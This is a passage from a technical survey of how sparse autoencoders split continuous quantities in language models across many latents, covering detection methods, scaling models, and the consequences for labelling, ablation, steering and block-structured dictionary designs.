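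Out of 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents, the cluster for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on a score that combined the two tests. When the tests were combined differently, months dropped to 105th. The tests narrow the search to dozens of clusters, but someone still has to look at each one. Engels and colleagues didn't know why they found so few interpretable features with several dimensions. Such features might be rare or have more than two dimensions, the clustering might miss them, or the researchers might not have recognised some of the high-scoring ones.

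Bhalla and colleagues argue that the latents for a manifold are united by when they fire, so comparing decoder vectors is the wrong way to find them. They took the top three latents for each of three quantities in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, days and temperature) and compared all nine under five measures of similarity. The three groups stood out most clearly under two measures of joint firing: the probability that one latent fires given that the other does, and the couplings described below. Neither the cosine similarity between decoder vectors nor the correlation between activations separated the groups.

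The comparison is small, and choosing only three latents per quantity probably puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Three latents spaced evenly around the circle of weekdays would be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5, and the latents between them that could link them in a chain would be missing. The comparison still shows that a researcher who has found only some of a curve's latents can't rely on cosine similarity to identify them as a group.

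### Checking a group against a measured variable

If the variable can be measured, the following steps can distinguish the arrangements in the table. Most follow methods researchers have used on language models.

The search for candidates should use both decoder cosine similarity and joint firing, since each finds groups that the other misses. Probes can find more candidates. Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from k latents, and counted a split whenever adding one more latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than a set amount. Adding a second latent raised the score sharply for the letter L but hardly changed it for N. They found more splitting in sparser SAEs.

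This kind of probe would detect a tiling but couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of split. If ten latents each covered a different tenth of a feature's occurrences and never fired on anything else, the F1 score would be 0.18 with one latent, 0.33 with two and 1 with all ten. The scores would be the same whether the latents covered ten ranges of a quantity or ten unrelated topics.

Tuning curves can distinguish a latent for a range of values from a latent for a related topic if the researcher controls the text. In ordinary documents, a latent for the Second World War would fire mostly near dates in the 1940s and could look like a latent for that decade. Using one sentence and changing only the year removes this problem, but can miss latents that fire only in other kinds of text, so the curves are worth plotting for several kinds. The share of inputs on which each latent fires is also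 worth plotting, because two latents split by topic may both have broad curves, with each firing on half of the texts at every value.

The next step is to order the latents by where they peak and measure how often each pair fires together. If the latents tile the variable with overlapping ranges, only neighbours should regularly fire together. Duplicate latents fire together throughout their range, and in a cumulative code every latent fires whenever a later one does. Latents for a repeating component, such as the last digit of a year, need to be plotted against that component.

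The researcher then needs to know how many dimensions the decoder vectors span. Take three invented latents, A, B and C, with decoder vectors

A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6), C = (0.28, 0.96)

The three vectors A, B and C each have length 1. Neighbouring vectors are 37 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.8 between A and B and between B and C, but only 0.28 between A and C. Singular value decomposition divides the vectors' total squared length among perpendicular directions. Here the first direction, which captures the most, accounts for 76 per cent and the second for 24 per cent. If the three vectors lay along one line, the first would account for 100 per cent.

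A path that needs two dimensions may still be straight, because a straight line that misses the origin also needs two. PCA can be used to distinguish such a line from a curve. In the worked case below, the first principal component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, so the path bends only slightly. With real activations, noise could easily hide a bend that small.

### Merging the group into one latent

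If several latents really divide one straight ray, a single latent could replace them without any loss. This suggests a direct test, which doesn't come from a published paper. On each input, add up the group's activations to get a total s, and replace the group's contribution g with s·v, where v is the same vector on every input. The v that gives the smallest squared error is

v = mean(s·g) / mean(s²)

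If the decoder vectors are all the same, g always equals s times that vector, so the merged latent reproduces g perfectly. No single v can match all the decoder vectors when they lie along a curve.

The table shows the test results for A, B and C, using the activations of the tiling latents in the earlier battery example. The best v is (0.704, 0.528), which points in the same direction as B but is shorter.

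| Charge | Activations of A, B, C | Sum | Original contribution | Merged contribution | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.704, 0.528) | 0.366 |
| 25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.704, 0.528) | 0.090 |
| 50 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.704, 0.528) | 0.014 |
| 75 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | (0.54, 0.78) | (0.704, 0.528) | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.704, 0.528) | 0.366 |

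The mean squared error is 0.186, or 19 per cent of the contributions' mean squared length. This percentage understates the loss, because the activations sum to 1 at every charge, so the merged latent always adds the same vector and carries no information about the charge. The error is 100 per cent of the variance around the average contribution. If the intensity also varied between texts, the merged latent would preserve the intensity but still lose the charge.

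Now suppose that all three decoder vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and that only one latent is active at a time. A has an activation of 0.25 for a charge of 25, B has 0.5 for a charge of 50, and C has 1 for a charge of 100. The sum of the activations is then proportional to the charge, so the merged latent's tuning curve is a ramp. The merged latent also reproduces every contribution exactly.

Nearly collinear vectors are harder to judge. If A, B and C were only 5 degrees apart, merging them would lose only 0.4 per cent of the squared length but all the information about the charge. Training noise could also easily put two duplicates 5 degrees apart. Tuning curves can help distinguish these cases, since duplicates respond over the same range. A stronger check is to put the merged reconstruction back into the network and see whether this changes the network's predictions about the variable.

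A loss on merging doesn't by itself show that the latents tile one variable either. Three perpendicular latents for unrelated features, each active alone and equally often, would lose 67 per cent of their squared length when merged. The test can show whether direction matters, but only within a group that has already passed the check for order.

### Grouping latents that fire together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents without choosing a variable in advance. They recorded which latents fired on each token in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, ignoring weak activations in GPT-2. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both fired by the number on which at least one did. This ratio, called the Jaccard similarity, keeps a latent that fires almost everywhere from seeming closely related to every other latent. They then removed the weakest links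 between latents until no connected group had more than 200. For each group, they collected text that activated it and applied PCA to the group's activations.

One of the groups looks like a small tiling. Its five latents, from layer 8 of GPT-2, fire mainly on the string of characters after the domain name in social media addresses. Four of them have their highest mean activations in different parts of the string, and the fifth responds mostly to lower-case letters. Clarke and colleagues say that further work is needed to establish how accurately the group measures position.

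Another group of latents, in Gemma 2 2B, represents rough proportions and fires on the word "of" in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". One latent is active in all these phrases. Two others vary in strength, and the "some of" latent is stronger for "many of" while the "all of" latent is stronger for "almost all of". These two resemble the pair of battery latents for "nearly empty" and "nearly full". In a sparser SAE for the same layer, with an average of 22 active latents instead of about 80, a similar group separated the phrases into more distinct categories. We would expect this if having fewer active latents encouraged splitting, but it is a single case.

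The method only links latents that fire on the same tokens, so it works best on tilings with wide overlaps. If the battery charge were spread evenly over its range, A and B would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and A and C would be linked only through B. With no overlap, all the similarities would be zero and the method would miss the group. Sometimes a shared latent can link latents that don't overlap with each other. In a GPT-2 group for days of the week, each of seven latents fires only on its own day, but an eighth fires with any of them when the token has no space before the day's name.

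Absorption can also remove latents from a group. In Gemma 2 2B, a group of latents for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". The SAE has a latent for "one", and its decoder vector matches the direction of a linear probe for number words more closely than that of any other latent in the layer. But it rarely fires with the others, which Clarke and colleagues suspect may be related to absorption. In GPT-2, a group of latents for months omits the SAE's latent for May.

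Clarke and colleagues found that latents in wider SAEs fired together less often and formed smaller groups. They suggest that latents become more independent as they become more specific. For a graded variable, another possible explanation is that a wider SAE could divide the same curve into narrower ranges with less overlap. A method that looks for joint firing would then find fewer groups even though the splitting had increased. Clarke and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that a larger SAE might have a separate latent for each position in the web address.

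The groups in Gemma 2 2B were generally harder to interpret, and the latents most active on the relevant text were often outside the group. Clarke and colleagues picked their examples by searching for interpretable groups, so the examples don't show how common interpretable groups are.

### Grouping latents that avoid each other

In a tiling without overlap, the latents for one variable have a different statistical signature: when one fires, the others don't. Bhalla and colleagues use this as evidence too. They reduce each latent's activation to sᵢ = 1 if it fires and sᵢ = −1 if it doesn't, then fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

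p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum covers every pair of latents and the second covers every latent. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j fire together more often than expected from the states of all the other latents, negative if they do so less often, and zero if the two are independent given those states.

Conditioning on the other latents removes many indirect links. If two latents fire together only because both tend to fire with a third, their coupling should be near zero. But this works only if the dictionary has a latent for the common cause. If two latents both respond to texts on a subject that no latent represents, some of the indirect link will remain in their coupling.

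Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings by predicting each latent's state from all the others. They then ignore the couplings' signs and group the latents with Louvain, an algorithm that finds densely connected communities in a network. Finally, they apply PCA to each group's activations and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which a low-dimensional manifold should produce.

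To tell how a group of latents represents its manifold, Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the couplings over all pairs in the group. Compact capture should give an average near +1, because all the latents fire together, and shattering should give one near −1. Dilution lies in between.

If ten latents form a row in which only neighbours overlap, nine pairs are neighbours and 36 are not. If the neighbouring pairs have positive couplings and the others have negative ones, the average is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. For three latents in the same arrangement, it is (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. The definition doesn't set a boundary between shattering and dilution, so the average is more useful for comparing groups of similar size than for classifying a single group.

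The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues had already studied all three with labelled text. The method also found a group they hadn't been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific writing. These examples show that the method can work, but calculating its error rate would require a full list of the manifolds in Llama, which nobody has.

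It is hard to tell whether two latents avoid each other if they rarely fire. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 1,000 would fire together about once in a million tokens. Finding no overlap in a sample of that size is weak evidence of avoidance, because independent latents would give the same result 37 per cent of the time. In ten million tokens, the probability of no overlap falls to about 1 in 22,000, but 32,768 latents form about 537 million pairs. If all of them were independent and fired at that rate, about 24,000 pairs would still never fire together. (These figures are not from the paper.) Real avoidance would be much easier to see in text that nearly always mentions the variable, but a researcher can collect such text only after guessing what the variable is.

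Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable". Many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of joint firing. Dilution, the regime they found in their Llama SAEs, makes this worse because it produces a mix of positive and negative couplings without clear communities. Goodfire also doesn't consider grouping latents after training the most efficient way to find manifolds.

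### When nobody knows which variable to plot

A researcher can't draw tuning curves without a variable in mind, but the geometry of a group of latents can suggest a variable to test. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of plotting a group and got the most faithful picture by projecting the network's original activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder vectors. If the points form a path or a ring, reading the texts behind the points in order along it may reveal what changes.

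Joint firing can also show the order of the latents' ranges. If each latent fires together only with the latents for adjacent ranges, one can start from a latent with a single neighbour and move from neighbour to neighbour until reaching the other end. This doesn't give the widths of the ranges or the scale of the variable, and it fails if the ranges don't overlap.

However, an ordered sequence of latents may not represent an amount. Clarke and colleagues found a GPT-2 group for the word "how", in which one latent fires on questions ("How did you guys meet?") and another on degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Ambiguous phrases activate both latents, and the points form a continuous path from one use to the other. This group could pass the checks for order and overlap, and merging its latents would lose information. But a point's position along the path probably reflects which of the two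 meanings is more likely, not a quantity that the text describes.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying the suspected quantity and measuring how each latent responds. For the group that seems to represent imprecision in science, they could write sentences that report the same measurement with errors of 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent, then plot each latent's activation against the size of the error. If the latents peaked in order on sentences not used to find the group, that would be good evidence of tiling. If they responded only to words such as "approximately", the group would be better explained as a set of latents for related vocabulary.

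## Effects on feature counts, labels and causal explanations

Researchers often treat each latent as one feature. They count latents to estimate how many features a network has, label them one at a time, and switch them off to see what the network uses them for. Each of these is harder when ten latents cover different ranges of the same quantity.

### How tiling could crowd out rare features

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so a latent that covers an extra stretch of one curve isn't available for another feature. Michaud and colleagues calculated how much this could limit an SAE's coverage of other features, using a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). Brill's model describes how a neural network should divide its capacity among many separate tasks when some are much more common than others and the error on each falls gradually as it gets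 more capacity. Michaud and colleagues replaced the tasks with features and the capacity with latents.

They assume that each latent responds to only one feature, and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. The average loss is then a sum over features:

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss it causes when present. The nᵢ add up to N, the total number of latents. Michaud and colleagues accept that real SAEs break these assumptions, for example through absorption.

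If every feature is either present or absent, a second latent for the same feature has no benefit. The best SAE with N latents then has one for each of the N most common features, and a wider SAE finds more features.

A feature manifold can change this if its loss keeps falling as it gets more latents. Suppose one is present on a tenth of inputs and its loss is n^−0.05. Once it has n latents, another one lowers the average loss by about 0.1 × 0.05 × n^−1.05. A latent for a yes-or-no feature that is present on one input in ten million lowers the loss by about 0.00000009, if λ is 0.1. The manifold offers the larger saving until it has about 33,000 latents, so an SAE that minimised its loss would use all of those before it found the rare feature. (This example isn't from the paper.)

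### Two regimes

To get a general solution, Michaud and colleagues rank the features from most to least common and assume that the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−(1+α). They also assume that each feature's loss falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to that feature. Frequencies drop quickly down the ranking when α is large. When β is small, extra latents reduce the loss slowly but keep reducing it.

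At the best allocation, one more latent must save the same amount on every feature, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. The saving on feature i is βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β). Setting this equal for all features gives

nᵢ = κ·i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

and κ is the number of latents for the most common feature. The SAE stops discovering features at about the rank D where nᵢ falls to 1, so κ = D^γ. Adding up the latents gives

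N = D^γ·(1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

The outcome depends on whether the sum in brackets keeps growing as D increases.

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as D^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). The powers of D combine to give D = (1 − γ)N, so the number of discovered features grows in proportion to the number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, an SAE discovers one feature for every four latents.

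If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N is then proportional to D^γ, so D grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). The number of features per latent falls towards zero as the SAE gets wider. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents discovers only five times as many features. The sum in brackets is about 2.9, so the most common feature takes about a third of all the latents. An SAE with 100 million latents would discover about 190,000 features and use more than 500 latents for each on average.

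A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature had a loss that fell as n^−β, while every other feature needed just one latent. With α set to 0.5 and β much smaller, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all represented the manifold.

If β is 0.05, the equal-savings condition gives nearly the same answer, 2.9 million features. This β is close to the worst possible value for an SAE of this size. The calculation gives about 5 million features for a β of 0.01 and 7 million for 0.2. The count is higher at the smaller β because extra latents hardly improve the manifold's reconstruction, and at the larger β because the first few latents bring most of the improvement.

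The missing features are rare. In the simulation, those ranked between 3 million and 100 million make up about 0.04 per cent of all feature occurrences, so leaving them out barely affects the loss. But someone studying a network may care more about a rare feature than about a slightly better reconstruction of a common one.

### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues say they can't tell whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds. But they give rough estimates of α and β. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They estimated α from the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents and, more speculatively, from the rates at which language models improve with size. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to their estimates of α, with β at 0.05.

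| Basis for the estimate | α | Exponent for discovered features | Increase in features with ten times as many latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model scaling, low figure | 0.07 | 0.98 | 9.6 times |
| Language model scaling, high figure | 0.34 | 0.78 | 6.1 times |
| Latent firing rates, low figure | 0.5 | 0.70 | 5.0 times |
| Latent firing rates, high figure | 0.7 | 0.62 | 4.1 times |

All four estimates put α above β, but in the first row the two are so close that the effect almost disappears.

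The estimates based on firing rates also seem to contain a mistake. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents by how often they fire and found that the rate falls with rank to the power −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the power as −(1 + α), which would make α between −0.43 and −0.26 and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. However, the slope comes only from latents ranked between 100 and 10,000, and the rates must fall faster further down the ranking, or the average number of active features would grow without limit. The α for rare features is therefore still unknown.

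Firing rates may give a more direct test. When many latents tile one feature, each fires on only a small share of the feature's occurrences. If the same number of latents is active at every point of every manifold, a latent for feature i fires at a rate proportional to pᵢ/nᵢ. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the highest rate in an SAE with 100 million latents would be only about 2.4 times the lowest. In the two Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate fell by a factor of 14 to 30 between the 100th and 10,000th latents. This suggests that those SAEs don't use most of their latents to tile manifolds with such a small β, but they could still tile a few such manifolds.

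Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured how quickly reconstruction error falls as SAE width increases, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs that cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The rate varied between layers, and the curvature of a layer's activations predicted it well. In the 9B model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93 per cent of the variation.

Curvature and dimension usually change together from layer to layer, so the researchers also trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds in which the two varied separately. Among manifolds of seven or more dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how quickly the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9 per cent. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly.

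These results show that the shape of the activations affects how much an SAE gains from extra latents, as the allocation model assumes. Zaher and colleagues measured only reconstruction error, so the results don't show how many features each SAE discovered. Outside the earliest layers, the error fell fastest about five sixths of the way through the network, where the exponent came within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. An exponent that large is hard to reconcile with a β of 0.05, because the loss exponent in the allocation model is the smaller of α and β. The comparison is only approximate, since Michaud and colleagues' β also includes the sparsity penalty.

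### What this means for a single quantity

The allocation model is about manifolds. A quantity on a straight ray needs at most two latents, so in the model it behaves much like a yes-or-no feature. A network could store thousands of quantities on straight rays without preventing an SAE from finding rarer features.

A larger dictionary can use more latents for a count or a date on a curve, but probably not millions. On the synthetic circle, the loss levelled off after dozens of latents, or after about four when the vectors varied in length. Gurnee and colleagues mention the concern about pathological scaling and conclude that it doesn't apply to the character count, because their larger dictionaries didn't divide the count any more finely. Pathological scaling is therefore a greater risk for features that vary in many independent ways.

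Even harmless tiling makes the number of latents a poor estimate of the number of features. If 100 quantities were each split into ten latents, the resulting 1,000 latents would make up about 6 per cent of an SAE with 16,000 latents but only 0.1 per cent of one with a million. A count of latents would include each of these quantities ten times and miss any features that the SAE had no room for, so it could be too high or too low.

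### Labels that describe the examples

Most latents get their labels automatically. According to *DECODE* (2026), a language model writes an explanation from passages that activate the latent, then one or more metrics score the explanation.

Labeling a latent from the passages that activate it works badly for a latent that fires when a line of text is 35 to 55 characters long. The passages come from emails, source code and other documents with fixed line widths, and none of them mentions a character count. The most obvious thing they share is line breaks. A label such as "text with line breaks" is true of every example, but it leaves out line length, which determines when the latent fires.

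More specific guesses can be worse. A count of 50 is near the end of the line in text 55 characters wide, but only a third of the way along in text 150 characters wide. If most of the examples came from narrow text, the label might be "words near the end of a line", which would be wrong for wider text. The label also wouldn't distinguish this latent from its neighbour, which covers counts of 45 to 65 and fires in the same documents, often on the same words.

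Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell them apart by reading the examples. The differences became clear only when they tested the latents on synthetic text with known line widths. They suspect that better automatic labels would have sped up the work.

Sinii and Balagansky at T-Tech checked automatic labels against tuning curves in open models and found the same weakness, although many of the labels sounded plausible. They don't report how many labels were wrong, so their comparison shows that the problem occurs in public SAEs but not how common it is.

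The usual scores may not reveal that a label is too broad. Suppose a latent fires only for temperatures in one fifth of the range, and its label is "temperatures". The label makes it easy to tell passages that activate the latent from random text, so it could get a high score. But only about one in five new sentences about temperatures spread evenly across the range would activate the latent.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests latents on newly generated text that should activate them. Eight of the latents it examined had an automatic interpretability score above 0.9 but didn't fire on any of the new text. Three of them may have failed because the relevant words came at the very start of the passage. Other latents with scores of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity between 0.4 and 0.7. A label that covers a wider range of values than its latent would produce this pattern,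 but so would absorption, and the paper doesn't show that tiling was the cause.

*DECODE* lists "incoherent splitting", where two latents divide one concept without a clear conceptual boundary, among the failures that come from the SAE rather than from the labelling. Tiling latents can look like this to someone who reads only their examples, because latents for neighbouring ranges may seem to respond to the same thing. Plotting their activations against the right variable would show where one range ends and the next begins.

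Labels are more reliable when the values have names. A latent for Tuesday is easy to label because the word appears in its examples, and "Cold weather and its effects" is a reasonable description of one end of the temperature curve in Llama. Such a label can still hide that the latent belongs to a scale. Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents on a manifold make sense only as a group, and that inspecting them one by one can suggest a false meaning. The labels for days and cold weather suggest that this claim is too strong in general, since a label can correctly describe one range without describing the whole scale.

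A researcher could improve the labels by giving the labelling model several versions of one passage that differ only in the suspected quantity, including some that don't activate the latent. For the latent active from 35 to 55 characters, these would be copies of the passage with line breaks in different places. The changes in activation would then point to position in the line rather than the type of document. This method only works once someone has thought of testing position.

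### Switching off one latent

Researchers often test what a latent does by setting its activation to zero (ablating it) and checking whether the network's output changes. Ablating a latent that represents a whole quantity removes that quantity from the reconstruction at every value, but if several latents each cover part of the quantity's range, ablating one affects only the values it covers.

In the earlier battery example, latents A, B and C peak at charges of 0, 50 and 100. Ablating B has no effect on a text about an empty or a full battery. A researcher who tested only such texts might wrongly conclude that B doesn't matter, or even that the network doesn't use the charge.

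At a charge of 25, A and B are both active at 0.5, and together they contribute (0.9, 0.3). Ablating B leaves (0.5, 0), which points in the same direction as the vector for an empty battery but is about half as long as the original contribution. The ablation therefore replaces the representation of a charge of 25 with a weaker representation of zero charge, and the network might respond to this new value rather than to the loss of information.

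Averaging the effect over many texts doesn't solve this, because a latent that covers a tenth of the range would have a small average effect even if the network depended on it completely within that tenth. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the effect separately at each value of the quantity, and by ablating the whole group of latents as well as each one individually.

In their main causal tests on the character count, Gurnee and colleagues changed the whole subspace that contains the curve. They describe the latents as useful for getting oriented and the subspace as better for interventions.

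### Turning one latent up

Steering a model means changing its activations to change its output. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives a common formula for doing this with one latent:

h′ = h + s·d

where h is the original activation vector, d is the latent's decoder vector and s is the strength of the intervention. If a quantity lies on a ray with direction d, increasing s increases the quantity. If d belongs to one of several tiling latents, a larger s pushes the representation towards that latent's own range and never past it.

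The next table starts with an empty battery, (1, 0), and adds increasing amounts of B's decoder vector. The angle is 36.9 degrees at a charge of 50 and 73.7 degrees at full charge.

| Strength s | Resulting vector | Angle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 18.4° | 1.9 |
| 3 | (3.4, 1.8) | 27.9° | 3.8 |
| 10 | (9, 6) | 33.7° | 10.8 |

At a strength of 1, the vector has the direction for a charge of 25 and twice the usual length. Stronger steering moves the direction closer to that for a charge of 50 but makes the vector far longer than any the network normally produces. No strength changes the vector for an empty battery into the vector for a full one. Someone who expected more of B to mean more charge would see the effect soon level off, perhaps with garbled output caused by the unusual length.

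Steering experiments on language models show related problems, although these experiments didn't use single latents. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple problems about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one answer to another.

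When the path followed the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the values in between, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. A straight path cut across the inside of the curve, and the probability jumped between answers that weren't adjacent. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any single valid answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with distances between the corresponding output distributions. For age, the correlation was 0.999 when they measured activation distance along the curve and only 0.36 when they measured it in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar difference in steering a model towards distributions of numbers with means from 300 to 700. Straight-line steering pushed the outputs far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve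 kept them much closer.

These experiments test straight paths between two averages, so they don't show what happens when someone amplifies one latent from a tiling. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains why steering with individual latents is often ineffective or brittle, because a single latent pushes the activation off the manifold. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing steering with one latent to steering with the group.

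Monitoring could fail in a similar way. Suppose an engineer wants a warning whenever a model processes a report of an overheating machine, and chooses a latent that fires on several reports of moderately high temperatures. If another latent covers extreme temperatures, the warning could stop for the most serious reports. A threshold on a single latent whose activation rose with temperature would avoid this problem. Adding the activations of the two latents would too, but the engineer would first have to know that both covered ranges of the same quantity.

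A latent that covers only one range of a quantity could mislead people who use it for steering or monitoring. This risk follows from how tiling works, and researchers have seen the labelling problem in practice. However, no published steering or monitoring study seems to document such an error, and how often these errors occur is unknown. Researchers could test for them directly and fairly easily with the character count in an open model, by amplifying one position latent at several starting counts, doing the same with the whole group, and comparing where the model breaks the line.

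### The complexity tax

Tiling also makes explanations of a network's calculations longer. Researchers often present these explanations as attribution graphs, diagrams in which the nodes are mostly active latents and the connections show how strongly one affects another. A quantity split into ten latents can appear as ten nodes.

Predicting a line break involves the character count, the line width and the number of characters left. A causal diagram with one node per quantity would have three nodes and two connections, from the count and the width to the characters left. If each quantity were split into ten latents, the complete diagram would have 30 nodes and up to 200 connections. A graph for a single prompt is smaller because only a few latents are active. With two active per quantity, it would have six nodes and up to eight connections, but the graph for a prompt with different line lengths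 would have different nodes.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model detects the end of a line with an attention head that rotates the curves for previous line length and current character count relative to each other. This mechanism works for any line width. However, the two most important latents represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a current count of 35 to 50, which, taken literally, looks like a rule for lines of about 50 characters. A researcher who had only the latents would need many such rules to describe the single rotation.

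The description in terms of latents may be true but more complicated than necessary, a problem Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". In their case, describing the count as a position on a curve removed much of the extra complexity. For other parts of the model's calculation, such as its choice of the next word, they had no geometric description and relied on the latents alone.

The researchers' experience is also the best argument for the latents. They first tried to explain the behaviour without latents, using probes and direct changes to the activations, and made little progress. They hadn't realised that the count and the line width were separate quantities, or expected the width to appear only on line-break tokens. They later concluded that they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line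 width.

The researchers used the latents to work out which quantities to look for. Several count latents were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested that they were dividing up a continuous curve. This led the researchers to the curves and then to the attention heads that compare them. If the SAE had had no latents for the count, they might have had no starting point.

Once the researchers had found the group, its latents also worked as local coordinates, because the relative strengths of neighbouring latents show where the count lies between their peaks. Gurnee and colleagues say that either the latents or the curve can describe the whole representation of the count, apart from reconstruction error.

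The curve was the simpler description here partly because the character count is easy to measure and vary. Gurnee and colleagues note that working out such a curve takes researchers a lot of time and is much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale. They describe their success as an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and call for methods that find such structures automatically.

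## Dictionaries redesigned to keep a variable together

When an ordinary SAE tiles a quantity, the cause could be the SAE or the network. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attributed the tiling to the network. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 512 latents on a network that encodes three-dimensional objects. Most of the latents fired in stripes along one spatial axis, and the researchers concluded that the network stores position as a set of discrete states. When they gradually removed a latent's contribution, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding along the axis. But an SAE that had cut a continuous curve into ranges would also produce stripes. Nothing would slide in that case either, because removing a tiling latent at the peak of its range shortens the vector without turning it.

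A better test is to keep the network the same and change the SAE. If a dictionary with a different objective, or a different unit of sparsity, keeps the quantity together on the same activations, then the ordinary SAE design helped cause the splitting. Miao and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but several other groups have built dictionaries that allow it.

### Blocks of decoder vectors

Dalili and Mahdavi's design, Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA), groups the decoder vectors into blocks of equal size, and each block is active or inactive as a whole. The encoder computes one coordinate for each decoder vector in a block, with no activation function, so coordinates can be negative. SASA then computes each block's length (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates). It keeps the s longest blocks, sets the rest to zero, and adds up the decoder vectors of the blocks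 it kept, each multiplied by its coordinate.

Suppose a feature has intensity a and its value is an angle θ on a circle. A block with two perpendicular decoder vectors can record both as the vector (a cos θ, a sin θ). This vector has length a at every angle, so the same block can stay active for every value. The vector's length gives the intensity and its direction gives the value, which a single latent can't record separately.

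Blocks remove the reason to use a new latent for each angle, but they don't stop two blocks from sharing a circle. If both span its plane, each can perfectly reconstruct the points it receives. SASA discourages this with a second term in the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(‖D₁E₁‖\* + ‖D₂E₂‖\* + …)

Here Dₖ and Eₖ are the decoder and encoder matrices of block k, and their product turns an activation vector into that block's contribution. The nuclear norm, ‖·‖\*, is the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly the block passes on each of several perpendicular directions. Every direction a block passes on adds to the loss, so training shrinks the unnecessary ones. A second block for the same feature would add the same directions to the loss again.

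For a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1, the lowest loss is 0.19 with one block and 0.33 with two blocks that each take two opposite quarters of the circle. (These figures aren't from the paper.) Dalili and Mahdavi prove a more general result for a feature spread evenly over a sphere of two or more dimensions. If only one block can be active and λ is small enough, every best solution uses a single block for almost all inputs. The proof doesn't cover several features at once or a curve with two ends.

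SASA should also keep a straight ray together. Its encoder has no offset, so the blocks rank in the same order all along a ray, as latents do in a TopK SAE without offsets. Two blocks therefore can't split a lone ray into ranges, and collinear decoder vectors inside one block act as a single vector.

Even with the penalty, blocks can use more dimensions than their features need. Dalili and Mahdavi tested blocks of ten decoder vectors on synthetic features of one to eight dimensions, and counted how many singular values made up 90 per cent of the sum of squares. For one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered this count from 7.1 to 4.2 on average, when 1 would have been enough. For eight-dimensional features, it lowered the count from 8.1 to 7.9. A researcher therefore can't tell from a block's size alone that it holds a quantity on a straight line.

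### The comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three kinds of ordinary SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using the same 300 million tokens of text. Every dictionary had 24,576 decoder vectors, with about 120 active per token. SASA grouped its vectors into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token. One of the ordinary types, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

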